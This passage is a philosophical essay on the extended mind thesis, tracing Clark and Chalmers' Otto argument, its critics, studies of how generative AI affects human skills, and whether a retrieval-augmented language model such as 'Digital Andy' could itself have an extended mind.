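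Kirsh and Maglio recorded the timing of every keystroke. *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action*, an earlier version of the study, mentions more than 30 players and six games. They also wrote a program, RoboTetris, that followed the classical AI approach. It identified the shape, chose a place for it, planned the moves and only then made them. A player who worked like this would make no unnecessary turns. A shape with four distinct orientations needs between zero and three turns, so the average should be 1.5. Real players turned such shapes more often than that, and sometimes started turning them within a tenth of a second, before the whole shape was on the screen.

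Many of these moves are best explained as ways to help the player think. Kirsh and Maglio call a move pragmatic if it brings the player physically closer to the goal, and epistemic if its main purpose is to make the player's mental work easier, faster or more reliable. For example, turning a shape as it enters the screen brings hidden parts into view 150 to 300 milliseconds early. Players did this most with shapes they could not yet have identified any other way. Some shapes look alike at first but can be told apart by the column they enter in, and players turned these no more often than shapes that were obvious from the start. None of the players reported noticing the columns.

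In about 1 per cent of drops, the player first moved the shape to the side wall and back. This lets the player count columns from the wall, but it cannot be progress towards the goal, since the shape ends up where it began. Players did it more often when the shape had far to fall and a mistake was more likely. Experts usually dropped shapes from about 16 squares up, and from about 20 when they had made this check.

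Kirsh and Maglio's best-known figure is weaker evidence. They estimated that turning a shape on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200. The estimate for mental turning comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images, and it seems to include the time they took to look at both shapes and press a key. The plotted reaction times ranged only from about 0.6 to 1.3 seconds across all angles up to 180 degrees, so an extra 90 degrees can't have added much more than a third of a second, which is close to the time the button takes. Using the button may still save attention and memory, as Kirsh and Maglio also argued, and the evidence from the early turns and the trips to the wall doesn't depend on this comparison.

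Later researchers disagree about how much experts rely on such moves. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland, in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, start from the observation that experts turn shapes more than they need to, and consider whether the extra views prime their memory. But in 2011 Marc Destefano, John Lindstedt and Wayne Gray reported that players made fewer extra moves as they became more expert. Perhaps players first learn to use the screen in place of mental work, and later need both less.

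### Does the tool move inside?

That possibility is close to Dennett's proposal in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that language and other habits learned from a culture reorganise the brain. The brain runs many processes at once, but learning to talk to oneself makes it behave more like a computer that takes one step at a time. For Dennett, the most important thing about a thinking tool is what happens when a person internalises it.

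Clark agrees that people internalise some tools, and he thinks recalled words guide much of thought. But he puts more weight on the tools that stay outside the head. In his view, a brain can keep completing patterns much as it always did and still become part of a system that reasons in long chains, because some of the patterns are now on paper.

People who calculate on an imaginary abacus provide evidence that a tool can be internalised, as Dennett would expect, but also that the physical tool keeps some advantages. Children in parts of Asia learn to add on a real abacus, a frame with columns of beads, and then by picturing the beads, often faster than other people can with pencil and paper. But Michael Frank and David Barner found in 2012 that trained children in India seemed to store the picture column by column, and could manage only three or four columns at a time. A real abacus can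 have twenty columns, and its beads stay in place when the user is interrupted.

### Otto's notebook

Few would deny that tools change how people think. In "The Extended Mind", the 1998 paper that Menary reprinted, Clark and Chalmers went further and argued that some tools are parts of the mind. In the multiplication example, anyone can agree that the written digits help the person work out 1,692. The stronger claim is that writing and reading those digits is part of the thinking, as much as recalling that seven sixes are forty-two.

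Clark and Chalmers argued for this with three versions of a task like Tetris. In the first, a person has to rotate shapes in imagination. In the second, the person can also press a button that rotates the shape on the screen. In the third, set in the future, a brain implant does what the button did. Most people would accept that the implant takes part in the person's thinking. But it computes the same thing as the button, and the only obvious difference is that it is inside the skull. Clark and Chalmers said that this difference can't settle the matter, because whether the mind stops at the skull is the question at issue.

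They generalised this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. When part of the world does something that we would readily count as part of a thought process if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thought process. Under this principle, we judge the outside part by its role and ignore its location, and it doesn't have to resemble anything in an actual brain.

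Clark and Chalmers added a second thought experiment to extend their argument from cognitive processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the exhibition, finds "53rd Street" in his notebook, and goes there too.

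Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide what she did. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, with his notebook in place of her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto whose body and brain are exactly like his, but who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and so goes there instead. If we explain where people go by what they believe, then Otto and his twin have different beliefs, though nothing inside their heads differs.

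Clark and Chalmers did not want to count every useful object, so they listed the features that make Otto's case persuasive:

1. **Availability.** The notebook is always with him, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. **Easy access.** He can get the information without difficulty.
3. **Trust.** He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

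They had doubts about the last condition, because a person can perhaps acquire a belief without consciously accepting it. In "Memento's Revenge", a later reply to critics, Clark used only the other three. He thought a book in his study at home would not meet them, and neither would Google on a phone, because people don't automatically trust what it finds. Another person would meet them only in rare cases, such as a couple in which one partner has always remembered names for both. In 2025 he returned to the subject in "Extending Minds with Generative AI", a short article about tools that respond to their users.

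Clark says the most common objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about 53rd Street when he looks. Clark answers that we could also describe Inga as believing that the address is in her memory, consulting it and then forming a belief about the street. We don't, because Inga simply remembers. If Otto has used his notebook for years, he simply looks, and adding a belief about the notebook makes the explanation longer without improving it. This argument is persuasive for ordinary use of the notebook. But Otto would think about the notebook if its pages got wet, and Inga can't inspect her memory from outside in a comparable way.

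Clark and Chalmers's argument needed only the common assumption that people have many beliefs they aren't thinking about, and they didn't claim that consciousness extends outside the head. They expected the view to have practical consequences. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, destroying it may be closer to injuring him than to damaging his property.

### The pencil and the mathematician

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have been the most persistent critics. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They say Clark would have to answer that it was coupled to the mathematician, meaning that the two affect each other, like Watt's governor and its steam engine. They object that being coupled to a process doesn't make something part of it. For example, a runner's shoes affect her stride and her stride wears down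 her shoes, but the shoes aren't part of her muscles.

Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* with a joke of the same form about a single neuron in a monkey's brain. The neuron is part of the system that sees a spiral in front of the monkey, but nobody supposes that the neuron itself thinks there is a spiral, or that it starts to think when it is connected to the rest of the brain. In the same way, the pencil can be part of a larger system that thinks without itself thinking. The coupling matters because it allows the notebook to play a certain role in what Otto does, and the argument rests on that role.

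This answers the charge of a simple fallacy, but Adams and Aizawa want to know what makes anything part of thinking. They suggest that thinking involves states whose meaning doesn't depend on convention. The words "53rd Street" mean what they do only because English speakers use them that way, while Inga's brain states, in their view, get their meaning without convention. Clark doubts that the distinction is so clear, and argues that it wouldn't matter even if it were. A person solving a logic problem may picture overlapping circles, where the overlap stands for the things in both groups. That meaning is conventional, yet picturing the circles is surely part of the thinking.

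Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages, which they recall and then read. We would count these pictures as part of a Martian's memory, so conventional meaning can't be enough to exclude Otto's notebook. Adams and Aizawa admit that they don't know how much of a thought process must have meaning that doesn't depend on convention. As Clark points out, this leaves them without a clear reason to exclude the notebook on these grounds. Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) also defends the extended mind against the charge of fallacy and the demand for a definition of the cognitive.

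Adams and Aizawa have a better argument from psychology. Human memory follows regularities. For instance, people remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, and remember more when they can group items. Notebooks, tattoos and photograph albums don't share these regularities, or many others, so a single science seems unlikely to cover them all. Clark replies that nobody can know this in advance, and that the processes inside the head may be nearly as varied. The brain seems to use different mechanisms for consciously seeing a cup and for guiding the hand that picks it up, yet psychologists study both. He is right that variety alone doesn't rule out a science of the extended mind, but such a science would have to discover something about Otto and his notebook together that we couldn't learn by studying each separately.

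### A cheaper explanation

Robert Rupert made this demand more precise in 2004. He accepted that people rely heavily on their surroundings, but argued that the embedded view explains this as well as the extended view does. On the embedded view, the mind is inside the organism and constantly uses things outside it. Otto's damaged memory, good eyesight and useful notebook together explain why he reaches the museum. If the two views predict the same behaviour, Rupert would choose the one that doesn't require psychologists to redraw the boundaries of their subject.

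He also argued that notebooks differ from memory. Someone who has learned that John is married to Sally will find it harder to learn, for another list, that John is married to Mary, because the old pair interferes with the new one. Otto could write down the second pair as easily as the first. Developmental psychologists also need to follow the same child over several years, which would be hard if a child who used an abacus in the morning and a calculator in the afternoon had a different mind with each tool.

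Clark replied that a Martian whose old memories never interfered with new ones would still have a memory. The features that psychologists find in human memory may show how humans happen to remember, without showing what remembering is. He and Chalmers had already argued that an explanation that mentions the notebook every time Otto acts is needlessly complicated. In *Supersizing the Mind*, Clark added that thinking can be centred on the organism without being confined to it. The brain does most of the assembling of the larger system, so psychologists can still follow the child.

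Clark has also drawn on a 2004 study by Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu in which people programmed a simulated video recorder. Everyone could look up the details they needed, but some people had to move the mouse and click on a grey box to see them. These people often relied on their imperfect memories instead and made more mistakes. The brain seems to choose sources of information by how quickly it can reach them, with no general preference for those inside or outside the head. Clark concludes that a boundary at the skull does little to explain how people solve such problems.

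But Rupert could accept the experiment's findings. The study is evidence that internal and external sources compete on equal terms in some tasks, which the embedded view allows. A shopper may likewise choose between the corner shop and the freezer by which is quicker to reach, without the shop becoming part of the kitchen. Since nobody has found an experiment that distinguishes the two views, Rupert's argument from economy remains a good one for psychologists who already manage well without the stronger thesis. It doesn't undermine the 2001 paper's answer to the critics of embodied cognitive science, which requires only that reason depends on tools, whether or not they are part of the mind.

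### Minds that extend too far

*Andy Clark and His Critics* (Colombo, Irvine and Stapleton 2019) explains that the parity principle rests on functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a pain is the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that functionalists must also accept cases of extended mind beyond Otto's.

Akagi (2009) sets out Sprevak's argument while answering it. A functionalist has to decide how precisely to describe the role of a belief. A description that included every quirk of human memory would exclude Otto's notebook, but it would also exclude intelligent Martians with different brains, and most functionalists adopted the view to avoid excluding them. A looser description includes the Martians and the notebook, but also much more. Sprevak says that, under the looser description, anyone in a library would believe everything in its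 books, and the owner of a graphing calculator would know integral calculus. He finds this absurd and concludes that functionalism is false.

The conditions that Clark and Chalmers listed would exclude the library, since its visitors haven't read most of the books, let alone endorsed them. Sprevak answers that the conditions conflict with parity. Suppose a Martian is born with a store of information in its head that it has never consulted. If we would say that the Martian already believes what is in the store, then by parity we should say that the library's visitors already believe what is in its books. Clark could reply that the Martian doesn't believe it yet. That seems reasonable for information the Martian would have to search for and might doubt on finding, although people who credit infants with innate knowledge may disagree.

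Akagi replies that Sprevak conflates the claim that a thought process can include things outside the head with the claim that a belief can. Scientists may pick out a process by what it computes, whereas we pick out beliefs partly by how they fit with a person's other beliefs and reasons for acting. On this view, while a student uses a calculator to work out an integral, the calculator could be part of the student's thought process without giving the student any knowledge of calculus. The distinction removes the most absurd results, but it makes the claim about processes rather modest, and Otto's belief still needs a separate defence.

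In *Extended cognition and constitution*, Kirchhoff describes the same difficulty as a choice between "cognitive bloat", in which minds include far too much, and an impasse over how precisely to describe a role. The impasse looks real, because brains and notebooks are alike under some descriptions and different under others, and no further fact about Otto determines which description is right for belief.

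Other supporters of the extended mind have therefore moved from parity towards complementarity, the idea that tools are useful because they work differently from brains. Otto's notes don't fade or interfere with each other, and the digits in a long multiplication stay where the person put them. Clark had emphasised this from the start, and it fits his account of reason better than parity does, since a second brain-like memory would add little to a brain that already has one. Complementarity explains why a tool helps, but helping a person doesn't make the tool part of that person. Kirsh, whose Tetris study Clark and Chalmers relied on, is more cautious. In a chapter that Colombo and colleagues summarise, he suggests that real cognitive extension is only ever brief. That might include a player and a screen for a few seconds, but not a notebook in a pocket.

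### When the museum moves

Another objection concerns reasoning, specifically how people update their beliefs. In 2002 the Museum of Modern Art moved its exhibitions to Queens for more than two years during building work on 53rd Street. Suppose Inga and Otto both hear about the move on the radio. The next time Inga wants to see an exhibition, she will probably go to Queens, and she may also realise that she can no longer meet a friend at the museum after work. Otto writes the news on a new page, but the old entry still lists 53rd Street. If he opens the notebook at that entry, he will go to the old address.

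The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2008 that this is what separates Otto's notes from beliefs. A person's beliefs respond to one another, usually without effort, while a notebook entry stays the same until someone changes it. Clark can answer that a careful Otto would cross out the old address, and that ordinary memory isn't as well connected as Weiskopf suggests. People who have just moved, for example, sometimes drive to their old house. So the difference is one of degree, but it is large, and it matters more here than differences in speed or location. If rationality means sensitivity to reasons, as Clark says, then a store of information contributes less to it when its contents can't respond to new reasons. A device that searched and corrected its own entries would be a better substitute for Inga's memory than any notebook.

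## People reasoning with generative AI

A chatbot that can search the web would probably have directed Otto to the Museum of Modern Art's temporary site in Queens. It could also have done things a notebook can't, such as comparing two exhibitions, planning his afternoon and writing a letter for him. Many people worry that those who use such tools will stop thinking for themselves. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates similarly warns that people who rely on writing will neglect their memories.

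Clark replies in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this view, human minds were never self-sufficient, even before AI, and the practical problem is how to build combinations of people and machines that think well.

History supports part of this reply. Doing long multiplication on paper doesn't make anyone reason worse overall, so relying on a tool isn't harmful in itself. But Clark accepts that a new tool may be bad or badly used. He calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) paraphrases as the critical practices that keep delegated thinking from degrading a person's own thinking.

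In *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, Frankel (2025) reports Clark's advice that people should think about a subject before they consult an AI, and treat the AI like a colleague who "sometimes has great ideas, but sometimes is entirely off the rails". Clark considers it fairly safe to let an AI gather publicly available information, though he would still check the result. He also warns that people who extend their minds into online services are vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

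Clark adds that the tools depend on people who think independently, because language models get worse when developers train them on too much machine-written text, a problem called model collapse. It may be less of a threat than he suggests, since Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that developers can avoid it by adding machine-written text to the original human text instead of replacing the human text.

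### Professional Go after 2016

Clark's main evidence that AI can make people more inventive comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other players could soon use programs stronger than any human. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using up to the first 60 moves of each game.

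To measure the quality of a move, they had the program KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two:

quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move)

If the program's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52, the player scores 97. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their records, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first departs from the records at move 10 scores 50, and later departures score lower.

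The quality of moves had changed little in 66 years, but rose sharply after 2016. Novelty also rose, even though every recorded game makes it harder to play something new. Before the strong programs appeared, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap almost closed.

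The study's title claims slightly more than these figures support. Novel moves became nearly as good as the rest, but the 60 moves from each game include at most one novel move, so most of the improvement came from other moves. A new opening may lead to better play later, but Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that novelty caused the improvement.

The researchers ran further tests of whether the players were merely copying. About 40 per cent of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves still showed the improvement. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had departed from every earlier game, so players could hardly have memorised the right reply, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too. Replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred move. Finally, the researchers added to the records 600,000 moves from games between programs,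 dated just before the change. Any moves that players had taken from such games would then no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

Players could still have adopted a general style from the programs, and KataGo's scoring may favour that style. But applying a style well in unfamiliar positions is a kind of learning. The study also measures what people can do alone, because professionals normally study with a program and then compete without one. It is therefore good evidence for Clark, at least about experts who have strong reasons to understand a tool's suggestions and opponents who will exploit any misunderstanding.

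### Essays, fractions and unfamiliar code

In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 volunteers as they wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used only what they knew. The ChatGPT group had the lowest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is related. *The Effort-Reward Mismatch*, an editorial, reports that 83 per cent of the ChatGPT users could not quote from the essay they had just written.

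Lower connectivity doesn't by itself mean worse thinking, and people who paste in text have less to remember. A later session is more relevant to Clark's advice. Volunteers who first wrote without help kept their high connectivity when they revised with ChatGPT, while those who began with ChatGPT struggled to engage without it. Clark concludes from this that thinking first makes "a huge difference" to the essays that follow. But only 18 volunteers returned for that session, about nine for each order, so the result is weak evidence. The editorial also suggests that researchers who find no harm may have more trouble publishing.

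Larger randomised trials measure both what people produce with AI and what they can do afterwards without it. Fan (2026) reviews many of them in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. Students given access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints but withheld solutions. They did 127 per cent better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably different from those of students who had practised without AI.

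Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found similar effects after about 15 minutes. In their first experiment, adults did 12 fraction problems, and some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and get one. They then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent and 11 per cent for people who had never had the AI.

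That comparison was unfair to the AI group. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could easily pass this test. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, fixed the problem by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, was not statistically significant.

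Liu and colleagues then compared people by how they had used the AI:

| Group in the second experiment | Problems solved without AI |
|---|---|
| Used the AI mainly for answers | 65% |
| Used it for hints or clarification | 76% |
| Had the AI but reported not using it | 89% |
| Never had the AI | 77% |

The low score of those who asked the AI for answers may be partly due to which people chose to do so. People who ignored the AI had almost the same experience as those who never had it, yet they scored 12 points higher, most likely because more able or more motivated people chose to ignore it. The earlier test showed no significant difference between the groups, but it contained only three easy problems. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so the results may not apply to people with more at stake.

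Other trials also show that the way people use AI matters. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those given access to AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the rest, and did not finish the work significantly faster. In a trial with 120 people, André Barcaui found that those who studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

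But Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised experiment with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In another trial, 968 people practised expressing empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. But hints alone are not always best. In a semester-long trial, students who got only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than students who got direct suggestions.

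*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people asked for more help with logic puzzles when it was made cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much they still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked.

Fan thinks the results probably depend on who does the mental work, but this has not been established because no trial in the review assigned that at random. Researchers can decide who gets a tool that gives hints, but they can't make people think about the hints. Fan also warns against using such trials to estimate the effect on whole populations. Larger datasets rarely include tests of what people can do alone. One exception is a dataset of 3.2 million interactions from an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students on the platform spent less time on problems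 it could answer, and their results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones.

### What a doctor or programmer still needs to know

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish skills, such as flying an aeroplane, from basic abilities, such as holding several things in mind at once. They think that a person who hands over all the practice to AI will almost certainly not acquire the skill, and that someone who already has it may lose it, because skills come from practice.

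Their main example of loss is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before they got an AI tool that marks likely adenomas, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the next three months, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without the tool.

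That is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors, which would be serious if the tool caused it. But as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes, the study was observational. It had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. If the tool was responsible, the doctors may have fared differently from Go players because they had help during the task itself, while Go players could study a program's move at leisure and had to find the next one themselves.

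Cash and colleagues are more hopeful about basic abilities. They argue that training people on mental exercises barely improves these abilities, so handing over some mental work may barely harm them. Their argument is only mildly reassuring, because an ability that is hard to improve may still be easy to damage. They also say that schooling modestly raises basic abilities. If it does, children who let an AI do their schoolwork could miss some of that benefit, a possibility Cash and colleagues leave open.

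Someone who accepts the extended mind might object to all these tests. It would be odd to judge Otto's memory without his notebook, so perhaps it is just as odd to judge a programmer without the AI that is always on the screen. That is right for some purposes, since an employer who needs working software may not care whether the programmer could have written it alone. The objection is weaker when the tool makes mistakes that the person has to catch. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the right answers, but an ordinary programmer's AI may not have them, and a programmer who never learned the library will find it hard to see when the AI has used it wrongly.

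*The extended hollowed mind* uses this kind of difference to limit the comparison with calculators. The comparison works when people hand over a fixed procedure or look up a fact, but it misleads when they hand over combining evidence, building an argument and judging it, which language models can also do. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested something close to this by asking volunteers to research a topic with either Google or an AI and then give advice based on what they had learned. Both groups relied on a machine to find information, but the Google users still had to put it together. The AI users spent less time learning, and readers found their advice less helpful.

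Clark's advice to treat an AI as an unreliable colleague is harder to follow than it sounds. A person needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad idea, and delegating too much can prevent them from acquiring that knowledge. A student who starts with a chatbot lacks the knowledge that the Go professionals already had when the programs arrived.

### Trust without checking

Clark's advice to check a chatbot's answers creates a difficulty for the extended mind. Clark and Chalmers required that Otto's notebook be reliably available, easy to use and automatically trusted. A chatbot on a phone meets the first two conditions. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* warns that people may also accept its answers without enough checking, because the answers are fluent and plausible. Trusting the chatbot this way brings it closer to being part of a person's mind, so following Clark's advice keeps it outside.

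Clark can reply that he was explaining when a tool counts as part of a mind, and that a mind can have bad parts. According to Frankel, Clark regards extension as neither good nor bad in itself. Trust can also vary with the task. A writer may accept a chatbot's spelling corrections without checking them but check everything it produces about medicine, much as people trust their memory for faces but look up telephone numbers. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), Clark says he expects people to extend their minds with "more personalized A.I.", provided that its information is properly integrated with what the brain knows.

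That kind of selective trust depends on learning where a tool fails, which is easier with some tools than with others. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) describe a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app and doesn't question it while it seems to be working. She drives competently with it and could barely find her way without it. If it sends her into a closed road, she finds out within minutes. A lawyer who accepts an invented precedent from a chatbot may not find out until a judge notices the error, because the invented case reads as smoothly as a real one.

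Even a simple list can mislead the person who relies on it. Frankel describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out words they had to remember. The researchers secretly added a word to the list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. Someone could deceive Otto just as easily by altering his notebook. A notebook can only preserve a false belief, while a chatbot can also develop it and supply new arguments for it. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats some delusions that involve chatbots as distributed across the person and the machine.

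### Words that arrive before the intention

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the original conditions for extending the mind suit only passive tools. In their example, someone at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, "but his writing is too …", and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it. The word expresses what the speaker thinks, although the colleague produced it. Generative AI can likewise supply words in the middle of a sentence, before the writer has fully decided how to finish it.

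Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtended cognition" for something between intending and extending. It occurs when a generative system's output becomes part of a person's intentional process of creating something, and the person keeps some sense of authorship. They compare it to pottery in which the clay begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. They don't count the AI as a second potter because they think it has no purposes of its own.

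They describe such cases along two dimensions. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. Depth is how finely its contributions mix with the person's, from finished works through sentences, words and letters down to signals in the body and brain. Asking a chatbot for a whole email is shallow, and they class it as conversation. Midtended cognition begins when the system contributes less than a complete unit, such as the end of a line of code that a programmer accepts. Many programmers now hand whole tasks to an AI and review the result, so the idea covers less of current practice than it may seem to.

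Clark could accept much of this description. The artist in his example discovers what to draw by looking at the sketch, and Clark has never required a tool to be passive. The disagreement is over whether the same conditions can apply to both a notebook and a system that proposes what to think next. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo have good reason to doubt that they can. With a pencil, smooth use is a sign that the tool is doing what the person wants. But they give the example of a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's stroke, where the player may feel entirely in control although the racket is supplying part of the movement.

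However, their own definition also relies on a feeling, the sense of authorship. They admit that people may adopt a machine's words because the words match what they would have said, but also out of laziness or fear that their own would be worse. Under this definition, all these people are authors if they feel like authors.

Telakivi and colleagues point out that devices such as AI glasses can affect how a person forms an intention, how sensitive she is to reasons, and how she carries the intention out. In their example, a woman ordering fish in a restaurant on a hot day wants a fresh white wine. A voice from her AI glasses suggests one that suits her taste and the meal, and she orders it. The wine's producer has paid for the suggestion, and two other wines on the list would have suited her equally well. She has reasons for choosing this kind of wine, but a payment she doesn't know about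 determines which of the three she orders.

We could better test the woman's choice by asking whether she would still accept the suggestion if she knew how the system arrived at it than by relying on her sense of authorship. The speaker at the conference would keep "abstruse", while the woman might ask for the wine list. Clark's cognitive hygiene could include this test, but she can't apply it by thinking first or by checking whether the wine goes with fish. The company that makes the glasses would need to disclose who paid for the suggestion.

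## Can an AI system have an extended mind of its own?

The woman with the AI glasses is still a person using a tool. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether an AI system could itself have tools that extend its mind, as the notebook is supposed to extend Otto's. To test the idea, they built a system and put Clark's own writings in its notebook.

### A language model with Clark's books

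Smart and colleagues named their system Digital Andy. Another team had already imitated Dennett by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further, in that case on Dennett's writings, so that its weights change. Digital Andy uses retrieval-augmented generation instead. The weights stay as they are, and a program looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's input:

1. The team collected 58 of Clark's publications, 979,769 words in all, and cut them up in two ways, into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections.
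2. A separate model turned each piece into a vector of 1,536 numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. When a user types a question, an app gets a vector for the question too, and finds the nearest 20 paragraphs or 5 sections.
4. The app sends these pieces to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, together with the question and instructions to use the pieces and to impersonate Clark.
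5. GPT-3.5 generates an answer, and the app displays it.

The nearest pieces are those with the smallest sum of squared differences from the question's vector. If each vector had two numbers instead of 1,536, a question at (0.9, 0.1) would be 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 from a paragraph at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 from one at (0.1, 0.9), so the app would choose the first paragraph.

The team put 20 questions to Digital Andy and to GPT-3.5 without the library, and judged the answers themselves. Asked "Who is Otto?", GPT-3.5 alone commented on the Germanic origins of the name, while Digital Andy identified the man with the notebook. The size of the pieces of text the app searched sometimes affected the answers. Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the app searched paragraphs but not when it searched sections, because one mention of a cat has little effect on the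 vector for a long section.

### How Digital Andy differs from Otto

Digital Andy's neural network and database correspond to Otto's brain and notebook. Many readers will object that a language model has no mind to extend. Smart and colleagues allow these readers to replace "cognitive process" with "computational process" throughout. Clark had used similar terms in *The Experience Machine*, where he applied the phrase "extended computing systems" to neural networks that use an external store to plan routes on the London Underground. This weaker claim doesn't require the system to have beliefs, so even a clear case of extended computing wouldn't be enough for an extended mind.

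Smart and colleagues draw two requirements from Otto's case. One is that the outside information must actually affect what the system does. This was in doubt for GPT-3.5, which could also identify Otto without the library when told to impersonate Clark, and so had evidently learned about him in training. To test whether this matters, they imagine that Inga remembers the museum's address but reads it in a notebook anyway. They argue that her notebook still counts, just as pencil and paper count for someone who could have worked out 777 × 999 in her head. It would stop counting only if she ignored what she read.

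GPT-3.5 apparently used what the app gave it. It sometimes mentioned the "retrieved information" although it was instructed not to, and some of its answers were worse without the library. The cat's name seems to be better evidence, since the model never gave the name Lolo when the relevant paragraph was missing. A more direct test would be to change the cat's name in the database and see whether the answer changed too.

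The other requirement is that the system itself must start the process that then affects it. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to see an exhibition. GPT-3.5 doesn't start the search, because the app finishes searching before the model receives the question. The process begins and ends with the app, so one could just as well call GPT-3.5 an extension of the app. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system. A footnote adds that the three authors disagree about how much this problem matters and that the view in the text is Smart's, so we can't assume that Clark shares it.

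The second requirement is open to doubt. Inga may pass a poster and suddenly remember the museum's address without trying to, and the memory is still hers. If recall inside the head can happen unprompted, it is unclear why retrieval from outside must wait for a request. Smart and colleagues discuss a helper called George who looks things up for Otto, and they allow that George might belong to Otto's extended mind if he anticipated what Otto needed. The app crudely anticipates what GPT-3.5 needs. The better argument against Digital Andy is that Otto uses his notebook to carry out his plans, which makes him the natural centre of the larger system, and GPT-3.5 has no comparable role.

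The verdict also depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to. The paper first defines it as the model together with the retrieved text, and later as the model alone. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, warns against this kind of slippage. If a model does arithmetic well only when connected to a calculator, calling the model good at arithmetic is misleading. He suggests describing the whole system that performs an operation, such as a model, its search requests and the web pages it opened, without counting the rest of the web. That is a sensible way to assign credit, but it treats all the parts as equals, and a thesis about extension needs one part that the others extend.

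### Agents that look things up for themselves

Smart and colleagues think other designs could qualify. In active retrieval, the system searches only when the model would probably answer badly without help. One sign is that the model assigns low probabilities to the words of its own draft. Usually an outside program checks those probabilities, so the model is still not quite making the request itself. In an agent, the model generates the request. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent as a language model with resources for planning, memory and tool use.

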